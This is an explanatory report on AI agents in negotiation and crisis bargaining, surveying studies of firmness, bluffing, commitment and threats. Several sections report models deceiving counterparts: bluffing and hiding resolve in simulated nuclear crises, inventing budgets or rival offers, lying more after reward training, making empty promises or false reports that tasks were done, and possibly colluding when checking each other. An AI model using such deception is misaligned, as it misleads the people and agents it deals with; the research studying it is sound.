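A hard line changes both how much an agent gains from a deal and how often it gets one, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose two agents are buying desks for users who value each desk at 100 dollars and can always buy one from a shop at that price. A courteous agent pays 80 dollars on average and reaches a deal in 90 per cent of its negotiations. A firm agent pays 72 dollars on average but reaches a deal in only 60 per cent.

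The courteous agent gains 20 dollars per deal and closes 90 per cent of its negotiations, so it averages 18 dollars per negotiation. The firm agent gains 28 dollars per deal but closes only 60 per cent, so it averages 16.80 dollars. A study that counted only completed deals would therefore rank the firm agent higher, even though it earns less across all negotiations. To do better overall, the firm agent would have to close more than about 64 per cent of its negotiations.

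The firm agent can do better than the courteous one if users lose less when talks fail. Suppose the shop cuts its price to 85, so either user still gains 15 dollars without a deal, and the negotiated prices and closing rates stay the same. The courteous agent now averages 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 19.50 dollars, while the firm agent averages 0.6 × 28 + 0.4 × 15 = 22.80. Red was in an even better position, because it could score 70 points whether or not Blue agreed.

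Luca and colleagues' data on sellers allow a similar calculation with real results. The last column of this table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal multiplied by the average markup over wholesale cost in those deals.

| Seller's emotion | Ended in a deal | Markup per deal | Markup per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 5.9% | 17.8% | 1.1% |
| Fearful | 9.6% | 15.3% | 1.5% |
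| Sad | 11.4% | 13.0% | 1.5% |
| None | 12.3% | 12.8% | 1.6% |
| Happy | 10.3% | 18.1% | 1.9% |
| Surprised | 18.0% | 10.7% | 1.9% |

Angry sellers got a higher markup than sellers without an emotion, but they made only about half as many deals and earned less overall. Surprised sellers charged the least and made up for it by making more deals. The figures in the last column are approximate because they come from multiplying averages across very different products. They are also low for every emotion because half of the negotiations couldn't end in a legitimate deal.

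Happy sellers got as high a markup as angry sellers but closed nearly twice as many deals. Their instructions, much like those of Therapist 2.0, were to keep a cooperative tone "while aiming for strong margins". An agent can ask for a high price without being hostile, and in both experiments the agents that combined ambition with friendliness avoided much of the usual downside of a hard line.

Bargaining hard can also be worthwhile, even if it loses some deals. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people and language models with Bayesian agents, which are programs that calculate their best offer from probabilities. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and earned the most, even though others often rejected their offers. The language models made cautious, generous offers that others seldom rejected, and earned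 about as much as the people.

An agent that can negotiate cheaply with many sellers loses even less from an impasse. If the two desk-buying agents could keep approaching new sellers at no cost until one agreed, both would always get a desk. The courteous agent would still pay 80 dollars, while the firm agent would pay 72 after approaching about 1.7 sellers on average. A person might find the extra conversations too tiresome to be worth 8 dollars, but for a program they may cost a few cents.

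## How AI agents fake resolve and how well it is detected

When an agent calls an offer final, the transcript of the negotiation seldom shows whether it is bluffing or ready to walk away. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) measured the difference by having language models in simulated nuclear crises announce what they would do and separately choose what they actually did.

### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

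Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in two-player games. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated more.

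Payne gave each option a number that the models couldn't see, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out war. Payne counted a model's signal as honest if its action that turn came within 50 points of it. In one game, GPT-5.2 bluffed by signalling a nuclear threat (350) but launching only a conventional assault (80), a gap of 270 points. A model can also mislead by announcing something mild and doing something drastic.

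| | Did as announced | Did less | Did more | Games won against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 71.7% | 10.5% | 17.8% | 8 of 12 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 75.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 6 of 12 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50.0% | 25.8% | 24.2% | 4 of 12 |

Only the "did less" column measures faked resolve. Claude, the most successful model, hid its resolve more often than it faked it. It had announced 84 per cent of its actions below 200 on the scale, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500, and 60 per cent of those above 500, went further than its signals. Payne interprets this as Claude earning trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Its opponents could see its signals and actions from the last five turns but failed to adjust.

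The scoring probably exaggerates this contrast. The conventional military options all lie between 40 and 100, so a model could announce border incursions (50), launch a full assault (80) and still count as honest. The nuclear options are mostly 75 to 150 points apart, so a gap of one step usually counts as deception. Payne also grouped the turns by Claude's action, and a very drastic action can't fall far short of its signal because few options are more drastic. Still, some of Claude's gaps were far larger than one step. In one game it signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175), then threatened the opponent's cities (850).

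A false signal in this game also differs from a false "final offer" because it can change only what the opponent expects on later turns. In Payne's detailed account of the procedure, neither side sees the other's signal until both have acted.

### Gemini's madman and GPT-5.2's late strikes

Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and the mismatches went about equally in both directions. Its reasoning mentioned unpredictability as a strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, compared with 14 per cent for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. In one game it wrote, "My reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait." Opponents rated its recent signals as not credible 21 per cent of the time, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the other two models, and it won the fewest games.

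Payne's instructions may have suggested this strategy. They described one of the two leaders, Premier Beta, as unpredictable and dramatic, with a decision style that was "intuitive with bravado", and warned the other side that Beta was erratic. Gemini borrowed some of this wording to describe its own style, and Claude wrote about its unpredictable reputation when it played Beta against itself. The instructions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also played Beta and never adopted the strategy. But opponents had already read that Beta was erratic and didn't need to infer it from Gemini's behaviour, so these games are a poor test of whether an agent can get a reputation as a madman by acting like one.

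GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint. Without a deadline, it signalled caution, acted cautiously and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. It escalated sharply as defeat approached, and opponents who had learned to dismiss its warnings were unprepared.

In one of these games, GPT-5.2 bluffed on turn 18 by signalling a nuclear threat and launching only a conventional assault. Gemini had noticed its pattern of "say-do" gaps and wrote that "a clear-eyed reading says Alpha is bluffing". But on turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), as it had signalled, so Gemini got the most important prediction wrong. A random accident built into the simulation then turned the strikes into all-out war.

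Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its record of restraint, but acknowledges that the surprise may have been a side effect of the deadline. The reasoning he quotes fits the deadline explanation better. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on territory and running out of turns, and did not mention surprising anyone.

### Threats that nobody obeyed

Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. The models made 285 conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent's next move was less aggressive after 27 per cent of them, and equally or more aggressive after the rest. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them. Claude made 34 and followed through more reliably, but its success rate was barely higher, at 29 per cent.

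The tactic's record here is poor, partly because of the game's rules. Schelling's victim gives way because resisting would be worse for him. In these games, territory went to whichever side escalated more, so a state that complied with a threat usually lost territory. In several scenarios, leaders were also told that backing down would be disastrous. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so even a "less aggressive" response never gave the other side what it had demanded.

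The comparisons between models are also shaky, because each model's record with or without a deadline comes from only four to eight games.

Agents misstate their intentions in other games too. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a sustainability game said they would do next with what they did. These statements turned out false 44 per cent of the time when the rules did not permit lying and 65 per cent of the time when they did. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. Empty threats of attack rose only modestly. Some of these agents may have changed their plans between turns, whereas Payne's models chose the signal and the action together.

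### False limits and invented alternatives

Buyers and sellers can lie about things such as budgets, deadlines and rival offers. Bargaining programs have long used deception too. Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained agents that feigned interest in items they did not value so that they could concede them later, and Bianchi and colleagues (2024) found that language models got better deals by pretending to be desperate.

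To count false claims, researchers give each agent private facts in writing and compare its messages with them, usually with the help of another language model. A "lie" here is any statement that contradicts those facts, whatever the cause. *PieArena* (2026) counts invented bosses and approvals, and false statements about the agent's own limits and alternatives. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also counts false deadlines, made-up rival buyers and denials of what the agent said earlier, but excludes hedged statements and claims about motives. These definitions affect the totals considerably. If the agent's instructions say its budget is 100, "My budget is 65" is a lie, but "I'd rather not go above 65" may not count, although a seller might react to both in the same way.

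AI agents seem to fabricate claims fairly rarely when nobody trains or instructs them to deceive. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four OpenAI models bargain over a house, with the seller willing to accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer willing to pay up to $235,000. The model o4-mini invented an outside option 7 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 5 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for people given the same task. With 100 negotiations per model, these differences could easily be due to chance. When playing the seller, three of the four models often revealed their lowest acceptable price early on, against their instructions.

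Some agents pretend to be weaker customers than they are. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents negotiated supply contracts as buyers who privately needed either large or small orders. Buyers who needed large orders posed as small buyers in about 14 per cent of their turns, which could protect them from a seller who wanted more of their gains. Buyers who needed small orders openly said so in about 65 per cent of their turns.

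### Dishonest sellers and trusting buyers

*Used Car Salesbots?* measured how honest agents were and how readily they believed each other. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In half of the negotiations, one side knew both reservation values, while the other knew only its own and the range its opponent's came from. GPT-5.2 rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 meant lying outright about its reservation value, 1 meant making misleading but technically true claims, and 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading. For credulity, 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them.

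These are averages over negotiations with an informed seller and negotiations with an informed buyer. The last column counts failed negotiations as zero.

| | Honesty of informed side | Credulity of uninformed side | Informed side's share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 1.06 | 2.59 | 30% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 1.03 | 2.45 | 32% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 1.18 | 2.30 | 35% |
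| **GPT-5.5** | 1.20 | 2.41 | 37% |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 1.24 | 2.59 | 38% |

All five models misled their counterparts, mostly without lying outright, though they could do that too. In a negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread wrote, "I can't go below $2.30." The loaf sold for $2.30 to a buyer willing to pay $2.64, so the seller got about three quarters of the gain from the trade.

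On average, though, the informed side got only about a third, whereas game theory predicts that it should get most. The uninformed agents made bold opening offers, and the informed agents moved towards them, much as the car sellers did worse when they knew the buyer's priorities. The experiment suggests that an agent can leave a false claim unchallenged in conversation without acting on it. It doesn't show that lying hurt the informed agents, since honest agents with the same information might have done worse.

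At other times, agents do use false claims in their reasoning. In one example from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer used the other side's false statement about costs when explaining a later decision. Agents seem more careful when both sides lack information. In that situation, four of the five models in *Used Car Salesbots?* scored below 2 for credulity, whether buying or selling.

### What agents learn when they are rewarded for winning

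*Used Car Salesbots?* also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as possible. Trained buyers pushed the price down by about 45 per cent of the distance between the two limits, and their honesty score fell by about 0.35 points. Depending on the training method, trained sellers pushed the price up by 35 or 47 per cent of that distance, and their honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72 points.

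The dishonesty may be a side effect of learning to push harder rather than the source of the profit. When the researchers changed how one method ranked the buyer's results, honesty fell half as much, but the buyer kept most of its price advantage. The less honest of the two trained sellers also gained less overall, because its share of negotiations ending in a deal fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the other seller. When the less honest seller did make a sale, its average price was slightly above what the goods were worth to the buyer.

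In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract, and a client played by GPT-4o chose between them based on what they said. Each agent then reviewed the session and revised its own instructions once. Without any guidance about honesty, the six models won 20–48 per cent of their bids after the revision, up from 2–10 per cent. The share of turns containing a false claim also rose for every model, from 36–64 per cent to 48–78 per cent.

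Lying alone did not win contracts, although Ying and colleagues conclude that deception wins. Before the revision, these agents had already made false claims in at least 84 per cent of their sessions, and they had lost nearly all of those sessions. When the researchers steered agents towards honesty instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid, although about 40 per cent of its turns still contained something false. Deceptive strategies did carry over better to new contracts. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, Qwen won all of its bids with a deceptive strategy and 67 per cent with an honest one.

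The client in this experiment could not check any claim and was not affected by the result. With a real client, a bidder who lies about its abilities may have to deliver the work. A buyer who lies about the most he would pay for a desk takes less risk, because nobody is likely to find out his real limit after the sale.

### What a counterpart can check

A judge who has read both sides' instructions can spot a false limit immediately. An ordinary counterpart has to look for other evidence.

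Documents are the best evidence about outside options. If the desk buyer says that a shop across town charges 65 dollars, the seller can check the shop's price, and if the buyer is right about it, his limit is real. A budget is harder to document, because a bank statement that shows 65 dollars doesn't show what he has in other accounts. A preference can't be documented at all, so if he claims that he would rather go without a desk than pay more than 65, the seller has to judge by his behaviour.

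She can compare his words with his concessions. A buyer who calls 65 final and then offers 68 has refuted himself, and she should give less weight to the next "final". Subtler patterns are harder to interpret. Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each negotiator's offers and calculated a rigidity index,

1 − 1.32 / (*a* × *T*),

where *a* is the steepness of the curve and *T* is the number of rounds. In a six-round negotiation, a steepness of 1 gives an index of 0.78, which means the negotiator made most concessions in one short burst. A steepness of 0.25 gives 0.12, which means the concessions were spread out.

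In this experiment, rigidity didn't reliably reflect a strong position, so a counterpart couldn't rely on it to test a claim about outside options. When GPT-4.1-nano had details of the house and its neighbours, it was more rigid with a strong position (0.71) than with a weak one (0.54). Without those details, it was much more rigid with a weak position (0.74) than with a strong one (0.24). The other models mostly failed to adapt to their position, or became more rigid when it was weak.

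A counterpart can also compare an agent's behavior across negotiations. If an agent told another seller that 65 was its limit and then paid 80 for a similar desk, its next claim of a 65 limit is less credible. A marketplace that keeps records could make this comparison for thousands of negotiations. However, an agent may really have a limit of 80 for one user and 65 for the next, and a seller who judges it by the model's general record would punish the second user for what the agent said on behalf of the first.

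An agent's behavior can also change with its circumstances. In Payne's crises, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. Its record without a deadline was accurate but poorly predicted what it would do when time was running out.

### Warnings from a monitor

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) gave buyers a small monitoring model, which they would not normally have. It had access to the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer when the seller seemed to be deceiving them. The sellers had instructions to hide a used car's failing transmission, so the experiment tested the concealment of defects rather than false claims about bargaining limits.

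The monitor issued between 83 and 179 warnings per 100 negotiations, depending on which models were bargaining. The researchers checked 60 of these warnings and judged 10 to be false. They did not measure how much deception the monitor missed.

Buyers generally did better with the monitor. They walked away more often (in one pairing, 41 per cent of the time instead of 8), and those who bought tended to pay less. But many still paid far more than the car was worth, as a buyer can know that the seller is hiding something without knowing what to offer. The smallest buyer model, facing a much larger seller, accepted a deal more than half the time despite the warnings.

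### When to call a bluff

A buyer who wrongly suspects a hidden defect can look for another car, but a seller who wrongly doubts a buyer's stated limit may lose a sale that would have suited both sides, because the buyer can't pay more and has to leave.

Suppose the desk buyer offers 65 dollars and calls it final. As with the unpredictable buyer, the seller should insist on 80 unless she is more than 75 per cent sure that he would leave, so calling is worthwhile if the probability of a bluff is above 25 per cent. In general, the threshold is

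*L* / (*G* + *L*),

where *G* is what she gains by calling a bluff (here 15 dollars) and *L* is what she loses by calling a true limit (here 5). If he had offered 75, calling would gain her only 5 and could lose her 15, so she would need to be more than 75 per cent sure.

The supply-contract buyers give a rough idea of how often such claims are false. About 18 per cent of buyers who claim to be small are lying, if large and small buyers are equally common and the researchers' two rates describe what a seller hears. A seller who assumed that one desk buyer in five was bluffing would accept 65 from all of them.

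Now suppose she has a check that catches 80 per cent of bluffs but also flags 20 per cent of true limits. Out of 100 buyers, 20 are bluffing, and the check flags 16 of them. It also flags 16 of the 80 honest buyers, so half of its warnings are wrong even though it classifies 80 per cent of the buyers correctly. Still, by calling only the buyers it flags, she averages 6.60 dollars per buyer instead of 5. The 16 honest buyers it flags go home without a desk. If the offers were 75 instead of 65, she should ignore the warnings, because a 50 per cent chance of a bluff would be too low to justify calling.

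This assumes that every bluffer gives in when called. An AI agent that has hardened its user's preference may state a false limit and then stick to it, so the seller loses the sale even though she was right that the limit was false. If half of the bluffers walk away, calling a bluffer gains her only 5 dollars on average, and the threshold rises from 25 to 50 per cent. The check is then worth nothing to her, since half of the buyers it flags are honest.

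She can lower the cost of a mistake by asking for 80 but being willing to return to 65 if the buyer refuses. Suppose again that every bluffer gives in. If 60 per cent of the honest buyers are still there when she returns to 65, a mistake costs her 2 dollars on average instead of 5. The threshold then falls to about 12 per cent, so asking for more is worthwhile even if she mostly believes the buyers.

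A government that wrongly dismisses a nuclear threat as a bluff may be unable to recover. If the highest risk it can accept is 2 per cent (what Ellsberg calls its "critical risk"), it should resist only if it is at least 98 per cent sure that the threat is a bluff. Gemini had seen GPT-5.2 announce stronger action than it took. That might have been reason enough to hold out when haggling over a desk, where a wrong guess would do much less harm.

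## Commitments that can be proved, and defences against them

When someone buying a desk calls 65 dollars his final offer, the seller can't read his mind, so she has to guess whether he would really leave. If a computer program is bargaining for him, she may be able to read the program. Seeing that it can't pay more than 65 dollars would make his final offer credible, as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer.

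### Programs that read each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a standard version, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two rational players both defect. A promise to cooperate doesn't change this, because it doesn't bind the player who makes it.

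In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) lets players submit programs to act for them, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and otherwise defects. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who switches to a different program makes the other program defect, and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the two programs are in equilibrium, and neither player has to trust the other.

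This arrangement is fragile, since an extra space in one copy would make both programs defect. Later researchers designed sturdier ones. One type of program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that two such programs cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other. A program can also simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two programs that do this could keep simulating each other for ever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this loop by having the program occasionally cooperate without running the simulation.

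Being able to read the programs makes both sides' commitments believable, but it doesn't determine who gets the better deal. Suppose the buyer's program pays 65 for the desk if the seller's program accepts exactly 65, and otherwise ends the talks. The seller's program accepts 65 if the buyer's program pays exactly that, and otherwise ends the talks too. Neither side gains by switching programs, because any change ends the talks. But the same is true of a pair of programs written for 95, or for any other price from 60 to 100, so the two sides still have to settle on a price.

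Language models can already read simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Newer models would probably do better, but these strategies were ordinary code, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way. An agent that runs on a language model can therefore prove a limit more easily if a short, readable program controls how much it can pay.

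In practice, an agent may know even less about its counterpart. It may only be able to send test questions, or may only know that both run on related models. Duclaux and colleagues modelled such partial knowledge and found that more transparency led to more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Who can change the program?

Suppose the buyer instructs his agent never to pay more than 65 and shows the seller the instructions. She knows he can rewrite them in seconds if she insists on 80, so they are hardly more convincing than his word. He could also show her one program and run another, or send a second agent under a different name after the first fails.

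Tennenholtz's players avoid these problems because their programs run on a shared device. An online marketplace could do the same for the desk buyer by showing his program to the seller, running that exact program, and not letting him change it until the talks end. But the seller could try to bribe the marketplace to release him, just as the house seller could try to bribe the person who held the buyer's bet. The marketplace would therefore need a reputation worth more to it than the bribe.

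An enforced contract leaves the agent free to pay more but imposes a financial penalty if it does. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) mentions smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Such a contract could send 35 dollars of the buyer's money to a friend whenever the buyer paid more than 65 dollars for a desk. But it would cover only the payments it monitored, so the seller could accept 65 dollars for the desk and charge 15 for delivery, much as Schelling's negotiators could hide a retreat on wages by adding fringe benefits.

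A user can also commit by letting an agent decide and giving up the power to recall the agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such a commitment is credible only if humans can't intervene. Mistakes then do more harm, because the user can't correct them. A buyer who accidentally typed 56 instead of 65 as his limit would lose the desk, because the seller won't go below 60.

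### Promises that an agent cannot keep

Some agents promise later actions that nothing in their tools or software can carry out. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls these promises empty commitments and gives the example of a chatbot that promises to remind a user of something tomorrow, although it won't run again until the user writes.

Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other follow-ups to four fairly small models that anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their replies failed. Most of the failures were empty promises, and the rest were false reports that the task was already done. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed only 4.4 per cent of the time, mainly because it usually admitted what it couldn't do.

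These figures are approximate. The automatic checker wrongly flagged some honest replies, and the researchers estimate that the smaller models' true failure rate was at least 31.5 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged its own replies.

The researchers then tried to reduce the smaller models' failures. They told the models how they ran and what they could remember, gave them rules about what to promise, or checked each reply and made the model rewrite it if the reply failed the check. The table gives rounded results for each remedy. Its last column shows how often models with a scheduling tool refused requests they could have met.

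| | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No remedy** | 46% | 15% | 7% |
| **Facts about how the model runs** | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| **Rules about promises** | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| **Checking and rewriting** | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Checking and rewriting worked best, but it only removed false promises from the replies. It didn't make the models use the scheduling tool.

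Tang and colleagues didn't study negotiations, but a bargaining agent could fail in the same way. A seller's agent might threaten to sell the desk to someone else at nine o'clock, or promise to hold the price until Friday, without being able to do either. A buyer who knows what tools the agent has can ignore the threat and shouldn't rely on the promise, whether or not the agent is sincere.

### Letting a computer launch the missiles

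A government could make an extreme commitment by giving a computer control of its nuclear weapons. A leader may hold back from a suicidal launch, but a computer won't take the consequences into account unless programmed to. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union partly automated the decision to launch with a system called Dead Hand. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and lost contact with the leadership, it would give launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who would make the final decision.

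Schwartz and Horowitz's *Delegating Destruction* (2026), first circulated in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*, tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. British respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans kept the decision to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO's attack. This table compares the two threats.

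| | 800 citizens (2023) | About 1,060 citizens (2024) | 117 Members of Parliament (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks** | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| **Willingness to back down** | Higher | No clear difference | 9 points higher |
| **Perceived chance of an accidental launch** | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The first group of citizens read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left this statement out of the later experiments because a real system might allow a human to override the computer. The omission may explain why the second group was not clearly more willing to back down.

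The politicians' answers are harder to explain, because they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent for both threats but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that, when a computer was in charge, the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

The first group's fear of accidents is also puzzling. These respondents thought automation raised the chance of a launch about equally whether NATO attacked or held back, so automation should not have made backing down more attractive. They may have expected Russia to switch the system off after the crisis, or they may have just been frightened.

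In every version, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin's order was real and, where relevant, that the automated system was on. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that an automated threat can have some extra influence if the target believes in it, but they don't show that a real government could convince its opponent to believe in it.

### The same tool for promises and threats

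An agent could use a provable commitment to give the kind of assurance that McManus thinks a threat needs, such as the supplier's promise not to raise its price again for four years. But it could also use one to make a threat more believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that the ability to commit helps agents both to cooperate and to extort.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar argument about assistants that act for individual users. An assistant that can commit credibly is more likely to get its way, possibly at other people's expense, so companies may enter an "arms race" to build assistants that are better at committing. Cooperation between agents can also harm outsiders. Duclaux and colleagues worry that AI agents assigned to check each other's work could use their knowledge of each other to collude.

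### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this sort of competition could push AI systems to commit too early. The argument is about agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too much bullying later. Whichever agent commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.

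In this argument, an agent commits first if it fixes its demands before learning about its opponent, even if it does so later by the clock. It then has no reason to adjust those demands when it learns more. An agent that learns about its opponent before deciding has to adapt to whatever commitments it finds. Each agent therefore gains by committing while it still knows very little, although both would be better off if they learned more first.

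In Crawford's model, too, both sides may knowingly risk incompatible commitments, but they understand the game, whereas Kokotajlo's agents may commit before they understand what they will be bargaining about. In one example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, and find out years later that they define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other defines it as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

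Suppose two systems have to share 100 hours of computing time. The larger system can use all 100, but the smaller one can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50 hours, because that maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each system two thirds of what it could use, which is about 67 hours for the larger and 33 for the smaller. If the larger system asks for 67 hours and the smaller one treats anything above 50 as bullying, they fight, even though both are following a reasonable rule.

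One could object that clever systems would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early would make them choose before they had thought enough. Another objection is that people seldom carry out threats or fight costly battles, so AI systems might not either. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself by changing its code, whereas people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, for example, one of Kokotajlo's friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make herself do it. Some AI systems may also be too powerful for others to punish, and so have less reason to worry about their reputation.

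A stronger reply is that committing early helps only if others can verify the commitment. An agent whose user can rewrite its instructions gains little by committing first, so today's bargaining agents have less reason to race to commit than systems that can inspect each other's code. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem would be a big one, and he supported his argument with reasoning and examples, not experiments.

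### Refusing every threat

An agent could protect its user by refusing all threats and making sure everybody knows that it does. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the kind of threat it might face. Alice announces that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides for him.

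Suppose that Alice would gain $400 if Bob left, that leaving would cost him $400, and that the advertisements would cost him $1,000. Her threat is worthwhile only if the chance that his agent gives in is above 20 per cent, because at 20 per cent the chance of gaining $400 is balanced by the 80 per cent chance that the agent refuses and she wastes $100.

But if Alice hasn't heard of the policy or doesn't believe in it, she may make the threat anyway, and Bob loses $1,000. She may also have bound herself to carry out the threat before she learned of the policy, the sort of collision Kokotajlo fears. Since the policy takes away her chance of winning the market, she has an incentive to commit before Bob does.

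The agent also has to distinguish threats from hard bargaining. Alice's only reason to pay for the advertisements is to put pressure on Bob. But a seller who says "80, or no deal" would just keep a desk that she values at 60 if the buyer refused. An agent that treated her offer as a threat would miss a good purchase.

There is little evidence on how well a policy of refusing to give in to threats would work for AI agents. In preliminary tests by Oesterheld and colleagues, some language models seemed inclined never to give in. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. These tests measured only how the target responded, so they can't show whether a known policy of refusal would deter anyone from making threats.

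### Agreements that bind only if everyone accepts

Schelling's buyer and seller sent each other binding oaths by letter, and each signed before seeing the other's oath, so their commitments could conflict. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for preventing such conflicts, called a Markov Commitment Game. In each round, every agent announces its plan. The agents then see all the plans and decide whether to commit to them. If they all commit, the system makes them follow their plans. If any agent declines, they all remain free to act as they like.

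Zhu and colleagues trained simple agents to maximise their own rewards under these rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, and to defect whenever there was no joint commitment. After training, they would also reject the plans of a partner who always proposed to defect, so such a partner would gain nothing by being stubborn.

In a harder game, an agent could gain 2 points in a round only if the other lost 1. No agreement about a single round could benefit both, so the researchers let agents commit to several rounds at once. The agents learned to take turns, which earned each of them a net 1 point every two rounds. In another game, groups of up to ten agents accepted more than 99 per cent of joint plans, helped by a training rule that favoured plans benefiting everyone.

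The procedure needs somebody to enforce the agreements, which the simulation did automatically. It also gives every agent a veto, so one holdout can block an agreement that all the others want. And it doesn't protect Bob if Alice can make binding commitments outside it. If she has already committed to running the advertisements unless he leaves, he may agree to a plan in which he leaves and she doesn't run them, because he then loses $400 instead of $1,000.

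A related proposal is to make every commitment provisional for a fixed time, so that each side could see the other's commitment before deciding whether to confirm its own. This might prevent some collisions, but it could also start a new race to confirm first.

### Giving the agent something harmless to protect

Bob could instead give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what he really cares about. He tells the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on advertisements against him. She can then threaten to burn the money rather than to run the advertisements.

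Suppose the agent gives in to 60 per cent of threats of either kind. Alice wins the market as often as before and risks the same $100, so she is no worse off. But when the agent refuses, she burns her own money and Bob is unharmed. His expected loss falls from $640 to $240, which is 60 per cent of the $400 he loses by leaving the market.

To test whether language models could adopt such a goal, Oesterheld and colleagues prepared 101 scenarios. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant or to burn an equal amount of its own money. An agent with the surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often.

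The researchers compared four ways of giving models the goal:

- a prompt that explained the goal and told the model to adopt it;
- fine-tuning, in which they trained the model further on examples of the desired responses;
- a three-step method, in which one prompt detected a surrogate threat, another rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and a separate prompt asked the model to respond to the rewritten version;
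- the same three-step method with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

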